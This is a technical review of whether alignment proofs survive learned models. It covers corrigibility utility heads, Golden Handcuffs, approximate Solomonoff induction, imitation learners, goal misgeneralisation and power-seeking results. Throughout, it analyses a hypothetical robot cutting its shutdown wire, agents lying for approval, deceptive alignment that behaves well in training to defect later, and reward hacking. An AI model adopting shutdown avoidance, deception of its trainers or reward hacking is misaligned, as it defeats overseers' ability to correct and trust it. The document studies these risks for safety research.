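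### Average error and worst-case error

The abstract describes heads learned "to mean-squared error ε", which is an average over data. The theorems require a bound on the worst error over all histories, which is a much stronger condition.

Suppose the learned truthfulness head's only mistake is to classify the false sentence "head office has already approved this" as true. This mistake changes the weighted utility by 12. If the sentence appears in one training example in 100,000, the mean squared error is only 0.0014. But an agent that maximises the learned utility has a reason to use the sentence whenever it makes the supervisor more likely to approve a useful action, so it could lie in every round. The theorem does not rule this out, because with a model error of 12 its upper bound on the probability of failure is 40, and a probability can never exceed 1. A head that gives yes-or-no answers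 can meet the worst-case condition only if it never makes a mistake.

The proof could use the average error over the histories that the agent's policy and corrected versions of it produce, instead of the worst-case error, because it uses the model error only to compare expected utilities under those policies. If no history is more than *k* times as common under those policies as in the training data, that average is at most √(*k* × the mean-squared error). A 1 per cent failure rate then requires *k* × the mean-squared error to be below 0.000009. In the example of the false sentence, *k* is 100,000, because the agent always uses a sentence that is rare in the data.

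This repair turns the problem into one of coverage. An ordinary test score is not enough, because the relevant histories depend on the trained policy and don't exist until training has produced it.

### Many steps

Nayebi's other main theorem covers agents that act over T rounds with a discount factor γ. Correcting a bad action in one round can change the rewards in every later round, and in the worst case all of those changes are losses. The theorem therefore requires each margin to exceed

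*m* = 2B_maxγ/(1 − γ), where B_max = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅

This condition is very restrictive. The margin for caution is at most α₄, so α₄ must exceed *m*. The weights are in descending order, so α₃ and α₂ must exceed *m* too. For Δ₁ to exceed *m*, 2α₁ must exceed *m* + 2α₃ + α₄, so α₁ must exceed 2*m*. Adding these bounds gives B_max > 5*m*. Since *m* = 2B_maxγ/(1 − γ), this requires γ to be below 1/11, or about 0.09. With the example weights, γ has to be below 1/32.

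The paper's appendix gives a limit of 1/3 for γ. It derives this by raising one weight at a time, but raising α₄ eventually requires raising the three weights that must stay above it, which also increases B_max. For larger values of γ, the appendix suggests clipping (capping) the rewards. However, a cap also limits the margins, and if it applies to the whole reward, the condition cannot hold for any γ above 1/2.

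At a γ of 0.09, a reward two steps away counts for less than 1 per cent of a reward now. The warehouse robot with no safety terms cut its wire only when γ exceeded about 0.76. For that kind of long-term incentive, the theorem therefore covers only agents that discount future rewards too heavily to act on it. The theorem still gives some assurance against violations that are rewarded immediately, such as lying to get approval.

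Nayebi replied to the commenter who raised lexicographic preferences that the four safety heads are one-step tests, so "discounting never creates optimization pressure on them". That would be right if the agent maximised each round's safety scores separately, but the theorem's agent maximises their discounted sum. Suppose the safety heads score zero once the robot is off, and ignore the small task term. A robot that waits and tells the truth scores 12 + 6 = 18 per round while it runs. If the supervisor is about to press the button, waiting scores 18 and then nothing. Cutting the wire without permission lowers the score on three heads, for a total of −12 − 8 + 6 − 4 = −18 that round, but the robot can then return to waiting and score 18 per round. With γ = 0.9, the discounted total from cutting the wire exceeds the 18 from waiting after three more rounds, and approaches 144 over a long run.

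In this example, the reward for deference itself gives the robot a reason to avoid shutdown once γ exceeds 2/3, so the limit on γ is not just a weakness of the proof. A designer could fix this by also rewarding the robot in the off state. With γ = 0.9, this off-state reward would have to be above 14 per round, but if it were too high, the robot would switch itself off. Choosing K involves the same tradeoff. The deference head at least leaves some room for error in the size of the off-state reward.

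The multi-step bound also gets worse quickly as the number of rounds grows, because its formula includes the factor 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …, with one term for each round. The table uses the example weights and γ = 0.02.

| Rounds | Horizon factor | Total error allowed for a 1% failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.0056 |
| 2 | 51 | 0.00011 |
| 3 | 2,551 | 0.0000022 |
| 5 | 6.4 million | 0.0000000009 |

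Nayebi's post says that the failure probability "degrades linearly rather than exponentially". It is linear in the size of the error but exponential in the number of rounds. The growth is exponential because the theorem measures control error from the start of the run, where a violation in the fifth round hardly affects the discounted total. If the agent were nearly optimal from every history it might reach, the same argument would give a bound that grows only in proportion to the number of rounds. That assumption again replaces an overall average with a condition on every situation.

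Another part of the theorem is weaker than it sounds. It concerns a meter that runs from 0, for full human control, to 1, for none. If the agent commits no violation, the probability that the meter ever exceeds λ in T rounds is at most exp(−λ²/2T). Over ten rounds, this allows a probability of up to 96 per cent that the meter exceeds 0.9.

The other part guarantees that the human is better off than if the agent had shut down immediately. It requires the worst expected task utility in any round to be at least B, which is also the highest possible value, so the two must be equal and the formula for the permitted error gives zero. Nayebi's one-step version of this guarantee allows much more error. If safe rounds are worth 0.5 on average, the example weights allow a total error of 0.4.

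### Is the remainder ordinary machine learning?

In the July 2025 abstract, Nayebi concluded that the remaining work is "the ordinary ML task of data coverage and generalization". He argued that the proofs settle how the objectives should rank, so reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the designer wanted) can only come from inaccurate heads. He also suggested ways to estimate each head in a language model. For example, deference could be estimated from the probability of a token that stops the output, truthfulness from factual-accuracy tests, and task performance from an ordinary reward model.

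Separating the heads seems useful because a developer can test the truthfulness head on its own, whereas a single reward score may hide a trade-off between honesty and helpfulness. The agent still maximises one number, but the developer can see the separate scores that went into it.

The claim that the remaining task is ordinary is harder to accept. Machine learning usually aims for low average error on data that resemble the training set, but the theorems require low error everywhere, or at least wherever an optimising agent goes. Nayebi's companion work on the limits of alignment gives a reason to doubt that developers can achieve this. He writes in his post that covering a large state space uniformly can take resources that grow exponentially with its size, so reward hacking is inevitable in practice. He sensibly recommends concentrating on the parts of the space that matter most for safety,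 but a head that is accurate only in those parts does not meet the theorem's condition.

The version in the February 2026 workshop proceedings drops the sentence about ordinary machine learning. Nayebi now writes that the results "do not constitute a turn-key solution for current LLMs" and that the next step is to develop empirical methods for learning the heads. The two theorems about learned errors and the abstract's reference to mean-squared error are unchanged. In slides from January 2026, Nayebi says that whether the failure probabilities are acceptable depends on the deployment.

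The new version also deals with impact penalties close to zero. If the smallest penalty is 0.1 instead of 1, the caution head needs a weight of more than 20 in the example, not 4. Nayebi suggests rounding every penalty up to the next step on a fixed scale, so that even a slight impact is penalized by at least one full step. This restores the margin for an agent that knows the true impact, but a learned head might estimate 0.001 where the true impact is zero, and that estimate also rounds up to a whole step. With steps of 0.1 and a weight of 21, the mistake becomes a model error of 2.1.

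## Do guarantees for ideal Bayesian agents survive a learned predictor?

Some safety proofs are about agents with ideal predictions, which a neural network can only approximate. An ideal Bayesian predictor starts with a list of possible environments and a prior weight for each. As observations arrive, it raises the weights of the environments that predicted them well and lowers the others. Its prediction is the weighted average of the environments' predictions, known as a Bayesian mixture.

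Solomonoff induction predicts with a weighted mixture of every environment that a computer program can simulate. An environment μ has a prior weight of about 2^−K(μ), where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for it (unrelated to the warehouse robot's shutdown payment K). The predictor's total squared error in μ never exceeds roughly K(μ), however long it runs, a result that *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* credits to Ray Solomonoff. AIXI is an agent that uses these predictions to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but a network trained on sequences from randomly drawn environments gets its best possible score by reproducing the mixture, so training is a natural way to approximate AIXI's predictions.

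### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) modifies AIXI so that it avoids unprecedented events. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as −L, for a large number L. After a long run of high rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying something new and a lot to lose. Whenever its expected value (a weighted average of future rewards) falls to −1 or below, it hands control to a mentor, a trusted human or AI policy. It also follows a mentor at random times, less and less often, to learn strategies it would not have tried.

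Suppose nobody has ever blocked the warehouse's fire exit. The prior includes a program for a world that behaves like the real one until someone blocks the exit, and then gives a reward of −L forever. Past data cannot rule this program out, because its predictions so far have been the same as the true program's. If the program has probability *p*, the value of blocking the exit is at most 1 − (L + 1)*p*. If adding this rule to a program takes 20 bits, *p* is about one in a million, and an L of about 2.1 million lowers that bound to about −1. The agent therefore never blocks the exit unless a mentor does it first.

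Ebtekar and Cohen prove this for any event that a program can recognise, provided that L is at least 2^(K(E) + C), where K(E) is the length of the shortest such program and C is a constant. The required L doubles with each extra bit in that program. They also prove that the safety rule calls a mentor only a limited number of times on average, and that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor at almost every step.

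The agent doesn't distinguish useful novelty from dangerous novelty, so it may avoid achievements that no mentor could reach. Ebtekar and Cohen add that it might build a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor might be unable to stop. They suggest that existing machine-learning methods could implement the agent if the reason neural networks succeed is that they approximate Solomonoff induction. But the proof would then have to hold despite the network's errors.

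### Errors in rare environments

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, study a network that predicts but does not act. They measure its quality by log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability it assigned to what happened at each step, summed over an episode. The training error η is the network's average log loss per episode minus the ideal predictor's, in bits.

Li and Teng show that the network's extra squared error is at most 0.7η when averaged over environments by prior weight, but can be of order η/*w* in a single environment of weight *w*. Their example is a network that predicts ideally except after one opening sequence, where it guesses at random. That sequence is certain in one environment but rare overall.

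Suppose the environment's weight and the opening's probability are both 2^-20, about one in a million, and η is 0.01. The network can then guess the next 10,485 binary symbols at random. Each guess adds at most one bit to the loss, but only about one training episode in a million includes these symbols. In that environment, the guesses add more than 5,000 to the total squared error, whereas the ideal predictor's total is at most 14.

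Developers can reduce this problem for environments they know to be important. If they devote a fraction λ of training to a family of environments, the part of the bound due to training error is of order η/λ, however rare the family was originally. The bound applies to the average over the family, so the outcome in one environment could still be very bad.

### Actions that the training data rarely include

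An agent's actions affect which predictions it needs. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) extends Li and Teng's analysis to this case. A behaviour policy collects the training data, and a deployed policy acts after training. The coverage ratio κ is how often the deployed policy reaches a combination of history and action, divided by how often the behaviour policy does, for the combination where this ratio is largest. If the behaviour policy enters an aisle in 1 per cent of episodes and the deployed policy always does, κ is 100. If the behaviour policy never enters it, κ is infinite.

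Suwandi proves that a network with training error η has prediction error in environment μ of at most order K(μ) + κ·η·2^K(μ). He also proves that the second term is unavoidable, because for infinitely many computable environments, some network with training error η has extra error of that order.

For example, suppose one warehouse in 1,000 stores chemicals and has a sign at its entrance, and the behaviour policy enters the back aisle in 1 per cent of episodes. Then only one training episode in 100,000 shows the back aisle of a chemical warehouse. If a gate there is open half the time but the network predicts a 75 per cent chance that it is open, the mistake adds only 0.000002 bits to η. But a deployed robot that always uses the back aisle makes this mistake on every visit to a chemical warehouse.

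The two kinds of rarity multiply here because the sign identifies the warehouse. Without such a clue, the network would have to make the same prediction for the back aisle of every warehouse. The same mistake would then appear in 1 per cent of episodes and add 1,000 times as much to η. Suwandi proves that if the observations before a prediction don't distinguish the environments, the bound on how far the network departs from the ideal predictor depends on κ but not on the environment's weight.

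These worst-case results show that a low training loss cannot rule out errors concentrated in this way, but they do not show that gradient descent produces them. Considering only computable predictors does not help, because Suwandi obtains errors of the same order from finite tables of probabilities. He leaves open whether limits on size, running time or the training method would help. He also proves that no single computable predictor can keep η below a fixed limit for episodes of every length, so a claim about η has to specify the episode length.

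### Why planning finds optimistic errors

For an agent whose total return lies between 0 and 1, Suwandi bounds the error in the network's estimate of a policy's value by

δ + √((ln 2)*c*η/2)

Here *c* ≥ 1 is the largest coverage ratio one chooses to tolerate, and δ is the probability that the policy enters a situation where the ratio exceeds *c*. With η = 0.0001, *c* = 100 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.01 + 0.059, or about 0.07. The bound is useful even when κ is infinite because the policy occasionally reaches situations absent from the training data.

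The bound is for one policy, but a planner compares many policies and picks the one with the highest estimated value. The planner is more likely to pick a policy if the network overestimates its value, and it usually ignores policies that the network underestimates. Searching over many policies therefore tends to select overestimates, even if the network makes errors in both directions equally often.

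One of Suwandi's examples can be adapted to the warehouse. The robot passes 20 junctions and turns left or right at each, which gives 1,048,576 possible routes. The all-left route leads to a successful delivery with probability 0.25, and every other route with probability 0.5. The network predicts the correct probability for every other route but predicts 0.75 for the all-left route. The behaviour policy turned at random, so it took the all-left route about once in a million episodes, and η is only 0.0000008 bits. The planner takes that route every time, so it succeeds half as often as it would on any other route.

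For any single route, δ is 1 unless *c* is at least 2^20. At that value the bound is 0.52, close to the actual error of 0.5. The guarantee is correct, but it can't prevent the mistake. The example also shows that an event with a very short description, such as "always turn left", can be rare in the data. Golden Handcuffs protects best against such events, but the network may not have learned about them.

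### Does the agent still call its mentor?

Suppose this robot counts a successful delivery as 1 and a failed one as −5, and calls a mentor if its best expected value is −1 or below.

| Predictor | Value of always turning left | Value of any other route | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | −3.5 | −2 | call the mentor |
| Network | −0.5 | −2 | always turn left |

The network's single error makes the robot skip the mentor and take the worst route.

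Suwandi proves that the two decisions agree if the ideal value differs from the threshold by more than

(L + 1)*b* + ζ

where *b* is the largest value of the planning bound over all the policies the agent considers, and ζ allows for an imperfect search. In the example, L is 5, *b* is 0.52 and ζ is 0, so the required margin is 3.1, but the ideal value is only 1 below the threshold. A cautious designer could raise the threshold by (L + 1)*b*, which ensures that the robot calls the mentor whenever the ideal agent would. Here the new threshold is 2.1, which is above the highest possible value of 1, so the robot would never act on its own.

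The same difficulty is much worse at the values of L that Golden Handcuffs needs. Its threshold is −1 and no value exceeds 1, so when the ideal agent acts on its own, its value is at most 2 above the threshold. The margin guarantees that a learned agent also acts on its own only if *b* is below 2/(L + 1). With L at 2.1 million, η must be below three trillionths of a bit, even if the training data cover every policy perfectly. Suwandi cautions that a larger L does not necessarily make an implemented agent less safe, because it also changes the agent's values and choices. But the proof requires a larger L to cover more complex events, and each increase lowers the limit on *b*.

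The safety of Golden Handcuffs also depends on very small probabilities, which log loss barely constrains. In the fire-exit example, the ideal predictor assigns a probability of about one in a million to a permanent reward of −L. If the network assigns a thousandth of that, its estimate of the value of blocking the exit can rise from −1 to 0.998. This mistake raises the average log loss by about 0.000008 bits, even if every training episode includes a blocked exit. Data from the real environment would not correct the mistake, because real rewards are never negative. A developer would have to train on artificial episodes that include the disasters, or build in the pessimism some other way.

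Mentors matter most in unusual situations, where the training guarantee is weakest. Suwandi shows that after a history that occurs in 1 of every 10,000 training episodes, the network's error over the rest of the episode can be 10,000 times η.

Even when the learned agent and the ideal agent agree about whether to call the mentor, they may act differently. Suppose there are two equally likely warehouses. In the first, aisle A is open and aisle B is blocked, and in the second the reverse is true. The ideal predictor gives each aisle a 0.5 chance of being open, and the ideal agent breaks the tie by choosing A. A network that instead gives B a 0.51 chance has a training error of 0.00014 bits if the behaviour policy chose aisles at random. With a threshold of 0, neither agent calls the mentor. In the first warehouse, the learned agent chooses B and always fails, while the ideal agent never fails.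 The same happens if the network's estimate for B is above 0.5 by any amount, however small.

Suwandi notes that this is not a counterexample to Golden Handcuffs under its own assumptions. The ideal agent also always fails in the second warehouse, so the learned agent is no worse on average. But although the deferral decisions carry over to the learned agent, a proof that the ideal agent is safe in a particular environment does not.

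The example relies on a tie, and a margin would remove the problem, as it does in Nayebi's design. If the agent chooses from a finite set of policies and every suboptimal policy is worth at least Δ less than the best, the learned planner picks an optimal policy whenever η is below Δ²/(2κ ln 2). With Δ = 0.1 and κ = 100, this threshold is about 0.00007 bits.

### Cohen's imitation learner

An imitator does not search for actions with high estimated value, so optimistic errors do not affect its choices in the same way. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an ideal Bayesian imitator that asks for help when its models of the demonstrator disagree. At each step, it takes the most probable models and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. The remaining probability is the chance that it lets the demonstrator act instead.

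If one model gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the imitator takes the first action with probability 0.6, the second with probability 0.3, and asks with probability 0.1. A wrong model might have predicted perfectly so far but now assign probability 1 to a disastrous action. The imitator asks instead of taking that action, as long as the true model is still among those it consults and gives the action probability 0.

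Cohen and colleagues prove that the imitator's requests for help become rare, and that events sufficiently unlikely under the demonstrator stay unlikely under the imitator. Their main assumption is that the true demonstrator is among the models the imitator starts with. In a toy simulation of a travel agent with three fussy clients, the imitator considered about half a million models. It asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, though most steps required no decision, and no client left.

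Michael Cohen presented this work in a 2021 post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Inner alignment is the problem of ensuring that a trained model pursues the objective it was trained on rather than some other goal.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, questioned how many requests the method needs. If many wrong models would each deviate at a different moment, the imitator may have to make a request for each one. If such a model takes 100 fewer bits to describe than the honest one, there could be about 2^100 of them. Cohen expected the honest model to be simpler, because a deceptive model must compute both the honest answer and when to deviate. Christiano replied that a short program can generate a longer one and run it, so a deceptive model can have a shorter description than the honest model it contains. That seems right, so Cohen's argument does not show that the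 number of requests is manageable.

Evan Hubinger, who coined the term inner alignment, first objected that the paper avoided the problem by assuming the model is a perfect Bayesian. He withdrew this objection after another commenter explained that the Bayesian part represents the training process, which selects among models that may be deceptive. He still thought most of the danger comes from the ways gradient descent differs from Bayesian updating. Gradient descent normally produces one network, so there are no other models to disagree with it. A commenter suggested training several networks from different starting weights, but Hubinger expected them to behave so similarly that they might all fail together. Cohen agreed that neural networks are a harder case because they lack the error bounds his proof uses.

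Another proposal in the discussion was to train a network on artificial environments and reward it for asking when uncertain. Its proponent argued that a network not optimising this reward would score worse in training. Hubinger replied that a deceptive model need not score worse, because it would behave well in training in order to act differently later. Cohen accepted that training on this reward could produce a deceptive model that makes a well-timed error. The proponent answered that the model could not tell training from deployment if the real environment came from the same distribution as the artificial ones. Hubinger thought this unrealistic for a competitive system, because text from the internet would reveal the date, or whether anyone had factored a particular very large number.

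Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that a component that predicts human actions does not need to model a world that lasts beyond the next weight update, so it is unlikely to plan for deployment. They also argue that a deceptive component would only approve the output of the part that imitates humans during training. A constant "yes" would work equally well, so gradient descent should gradually replace the component. Cohen and Hutter say this argument is not conclusive and depends on the network's architecture.

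The second argument also seems weaker if the component already approves with near certainty in every training example. The weights that determine when it would refuse then have almost no effect on the training score, so gradient descent would change them very little.

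## Does training on the right objective produce an agent that pursues it?

Two networks that act identically on the training examples get the same score, even if they would act differently everywhere else. This is true even when the developer trains on an objective with proven alignment properties and computes every reward correctly.

Suppose a developer trains the warehouse robot with the shutdown reward used in the proof, K = 10, but a locked panel covers the button's wire throughout training. The robot can only deliver boxes or press its own button, and delivering is the best policy for any K below about 12.3. A network that acts as if shutdown were worth nothing therefore earns the same reward as one that acts as if it were worth 10. If someone later leaves the panel open, the first network cuts the wire. The theorem about K = 10 is still true, but it applies only to the second network.

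Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call a training environment ambiguous if some other objective has the same optimal policies as the training objective on all the training data. They consider a training method that may output any agent that is optimal on that data. They prove that if the other objective diverges badly from the intended one outside the training data, the method may output an agent that goal misgeneralises. By their definition, such an agent is optimal for the intended objective in training, but in new situations it is optimal for the other objective and does very badly on the intended one. A robot that drives into walls in a new warehouse is not goal misgeneralising, because it isn't competent at anything there.

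The main application is honesty. An engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and a network learns to predict the labels. Even if every label is correct, the network may learn to predict the engineer's verdict instead of whether the code is correct. The two differ only when the code is too subtle for the engineer to judge correctly. The result shows that this can happen, but not that it is likely. It also doesn't cover methods that favour some equally successful agents over others, for example by inspecting their internal workings.

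### Inner alignment and deceptive alignment

The best-known version of this argument is in Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They consider networks that run their own search, comparing possible plans and choosing the one that scores best on some internal objective. They call such a network a mesa-optimiser and its internal objective the mesa-objective. The objective used in training is the base objective. Inner alignment means matching the mesa-objective to the base objective, while outer alignment means matching the base objective to what the developers want. Proofs about K = 10 help with outer alignment, but Hubinger and colleagues write that "safety properties of the base optimizer may not transfer to the mesa-optimizer".

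The simplest example in "Risks from Learned Optimization" is an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and we couldn't tell which until we tested it in a different maze, such as one with blue doors. The paper gives several reasons why an agent might learn the wrong objective. One is that there are many more wrong objectives than right ones, so some of the wrong ones are probably simpler. Another is that a wrong objective can take less computation to pursue. Humans who cared only about spreading their genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers their chances of reproducing, whereas humans who dislike pain avoid stubbing their toes without that calculation.

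Training on blue doors would fix the red-door problem, but it might not fix deceptive alignment. In deceptive alignment, a mesa-optimiser with the wrong objective behaves well in training so that training does not change that objective. In their example, the base objective is to reach corner A of a small grid, but the agent's own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. The agent gets five attempts, and the developers update it only after each of the first two. If it goes to B during training, the update makes it go to A from then on, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two attempts, it can go to B in the remaining three.

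Hubinger and colleagues list three conditions for this to happen:

1. The agent's objective extends beyond the next update to its weights.
2. The agent can model the fact that training selects for a base objective, and has some idea what that objective is.
3. The agent expects the threat of modification to end.

Myopic training aims to prevent the first. The paper treats deceptive alignment as hypothetical and includes no experiments, but the example shows why extra training data may not help if the agent recognises it as training.

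### The CoinRun experiment

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of the simpler, non-deceptive failure. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. The researchers trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin at the far right, and then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

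An agent that ignores the coin sometimes runs into it anyway, so the raw success rate is misleading. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive.

More varied training largely solved the problem. Langosco and colleagues greatly improved the results by placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for agents to pursue coins anywhere.

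Another test by Langosco and colleagues raises a problem for theories that assign a trained agent a single goal. Their agents had two parts: an actor that chose actions and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was touching the wall at the end of the level. But when the researchers made that wall permeable, the agent went through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases. The actor had apparently learned "move right" and the critic "reach the wall", rather than "get the coin".

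### Goals compatible with training

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) use the same ambiguity to derive a result about shutdown. They define the training-compatible goal set as the set of reward functions for which the trained agent's action is optimal in every state it visited during training. They then put the agent in a new state where it can shut down or do something else. Each state has its own reward, so changing the rewards of unvisited states never removes a goal from the set.

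The proof works by swapping rewards. Suppose the robot is in an unfamiliar warehouse with three aisles, and it can stay in any of them forever. With γ = 0.9, staying in an aisle is worth 10 times the aisle's reward, whereas the robot collects the reward for shutdown only once. Consider a goal that makes shutdown optimal:

| Goal | Reward for shutdown | Rewards for the three aisles | Value of shutdown | Value of the best aisle |
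|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 10 | 5 |
| Swap with first aisle | 0.5 | 10, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.5 | 100 |
| Swap with second aisle | 0.3 | 0.5, 10, 0.2 | 0.3 | 100 |
| Swap with third aisle | 0.2 | 0.5, 0.3, 10 | 0.2 | 100 |

All four goals fit the training data equally well, but only the original favours shutdown. No two shutdown-favouring goals produce the same goal after these swaps, so at least three quarters of the goals that fit the data make the agent avoid shutdown. With *n* states that the agent can keep returning to, the fraction is at least *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 99 per cent when *n* is 99.

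Turner and colleagues proved their power-seeking theorems for optimal agents with arbitrary goals. Krakovna and Kramar extend the conclusion to trained agents whose goals are compatible with their training. Their result carries a property from optimal agents to trained ones, but the property is unwanted. They assume that the agent's goal is chosen at random from the compatible ones, an assumption Thorstad rejects. They also assume that the agent learns a goal at all, that the environment has finitely many states and actions, that no reward is negative, and that the agent gives enough weight to the future.

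The theorem's strongest assumption is that the agent cannot reach any state it saw in training from the new state. The shutdown state must also be new. The theorem therefore does not cover a robot that supervisors regularly switched off during training, unless its new off state counts as different from the old one. The mathematics allows this because each state has a separate reward. But a network would probably treat two similar off switches alike, which is the central point of Thorstad's objection.

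The CoinRun results are also hard to reconcile with the idea that training picks goals at random. If it did, agents trained from different starting weights should have pursued many different things, but Langosco and colleagues found consistent behaviour across training runs. A commenter on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues more generally that counting possible goals proves nothing without an account of which ones neural networks tend to learn. That seems right, but like Thorstad's objection, it does not restore the guarantee that an agent trained on the right objective will pursue it.

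### Is reward the agent's goal?

In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alexander Turner, the first author of the power-seeking theorems, argues that reinforcement learning (training an agent by rewarding its actions) will not generally produce reward optimisers. He defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing its task to completing the task without reward.

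In Turner's example, a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. Each press makes the robot more likely to repeat the kinds of actions that came before it, such as picking up trash. The robot has never earned a reward by pressing the button itself, so training has not reinforced that behavior. Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will reach the optimal policy, but they require it to explore far more widely than a real agent could. Turner notes that an AI that tried every action at least once would quickly destroy itself.

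If Turner is right, theorems about reward maximisers, whether alarming or reassuring, may not apply to trained networks. With K = 0, the optimal policy cuts the wire, but a robot that never tried cutting it in training was never rewarded for it and may never learn to. With K = 10, the robot may leave the wire alone for the same reason, and the balance in the proof would then not explain its behaviour. Turner also denies that real reinforcement learning approaches AIXI in the limit. If that is correct, proofs about modified versions of AIXI, such as Golden Handcuffs, would be less relevant.

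Training selects for high reward, but Turner argues that this need not produce agents that seek reward, because it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward, such as collecting trash. Evolution selected humans for genetic fitness, but most people do not make that their goal.

Critics point out that training on the right objective does not always produce an agent that pursues it. If a grader sometimes rewards bad work, an agent that predicts the grader's verdict will outscore one that does the task well, and gradient descent will favour the predictor. This argument is strong when training contains many such mistakes, but when it contains none, the two agents get the same score and the argument gives no reason to expect either.

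Others object that Turner's argument covers too few algorithms. *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer gwern, who argues that reward is the target for a broad range of them, such as those that plan by searching for the actions with the highest predicted reward. In a note added in 2023, Turner limited his essay to methods that adjust a policy directly without a model of the environment, including the method used in CoinRun. But even a planner has to learn its reward predictor from data, and Hubinger and colleagues note that the data do not determine what the predictor will output in unfamiliar situations.

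Language models raise a further difficulty that the essay did not analyse. They learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so training could reinforce thoughts about reward that they already have. Turner has since accepted this point and now considers reward optimisers more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doubts that ordinary training will produce them.

*The behavioral selection model* and a follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, treat the disagreement as one training scores cannot settle. They describe three kinds of motivation that could all produce the best-scoring behaviour. Fitness-seekers want reward, or something close to it, for its own sake. Schemers want influence after training for some other long-term purpose, and kludges are collections of habits, such as flattering users, that happened to score well. Redwood Research's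 *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) argues that current models' misbehaviour increasingly resembles fitness-seeking, although it is still somewhat incoherent. A theorem about optimal policies might describe a fitness-seeker fairly well in training. After deployment, the theorem would apply only if the agent still expected someone to reward it by the same rule.

### How learned goals generalise

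Recent experiments have begun to measure which goals networks learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. They then trained some of the agents on a different object. They tested 108 agents on 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes the agents had never seen, and recorded which object each agent reached first.

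The agents' choices were fairly coherent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and these scores predicted the more popular object in 89.73 per cent of held-out pairs. The agents tended to prefer objects that resembled their training goals, usually in shape more than colour. This supports Thorstad's view that networks learn general features, and counts against the idea that they acquire goals at random. But the features that carry over depend on the network, and may not be the ones the developer intended.

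Preferences from the first round of training also persisted after the second. Brown and Young explain this with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training on an object changes the values of its features until the total reaches a fixed level. In a simplified version where all features are equally easy to learn and the level is 4, training on a red cross and then a black cross gives:

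| Stage | Red | Black | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After training on the red cross | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| After training on the black cross | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The cross was already worth 2 when the second round began, so black had to gain only 1. The agent still values red more than black, although its latest goal was black. The model predicts that an agent choosing between a red ring and a black ring will pick the red one about 73 per cent of the time. Training in the opposite order makes the agent prefer black.

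The full model has 57 fitted parameters for 298 agents. Even when Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one round of training, it predicted the behaviour of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of training did almost as well, so order probably matters less than it seems to in the example. All the experiments used one type of network, one training algorithm and simple mazes. Still, the results are a warning for anyone who adds a proven shutdown objective as the last stage of training, because the proof doesn't cover goals left over from earlier stages.

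Training on correct answers can also produce unwanted behaviour. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, a language model wrote solutions under one prompt and was then trained on them under another. According to Azarbal's summary, this can increase reward hacking even when the labels are perfect and the test problems come from the same distribution as the training problems. In 32 per cent of the reasoning traces that accompanied the solutions, the model stated an intention to pass the tests. One plausible explanation is that training reinforced this reasoning along with the correct answers.

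### Searching for the cases that matter

A developer can reduce ambiguity by training on situations where the intended goal and its rivals call for different actions, but these situations may be rare. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) consider training that gets within ε of the best possible average score, on a scale from 0 to 1. They prove that if such situations make up no more than a fraction ε of the training data, a policy that always pursues the wrong goal can still score that well. For example, if the goals call for different actions in 1 per cent of the training data, a policy that always pursues the wrong one can score within 0.01 of the best possible average.

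Their remedy is to have an adversary choose the training levels where the agent has the most regret, which is the gap between its score and the best possible score on that level. If training brings the worst-case regret below ε, the agent is within ε of optimal on every mixture of the available levels, however rare some of them were originally.

In two of the three maze games, ordinary training produced agents with the wrong goal until about 10 per cent of levels distinguished it from the right one. In the third, about 1 per cent was enough. The best adversary, which could calculate the highest possible score exactly, succeeded in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals. When the adversary had to estimate that score from the agent's past results, it did worse than ordinary training in the most complex game. The agent had rarely scored well on the levels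 that distinguished the goals, so the adversary underestimated how much the agent could improve on them.

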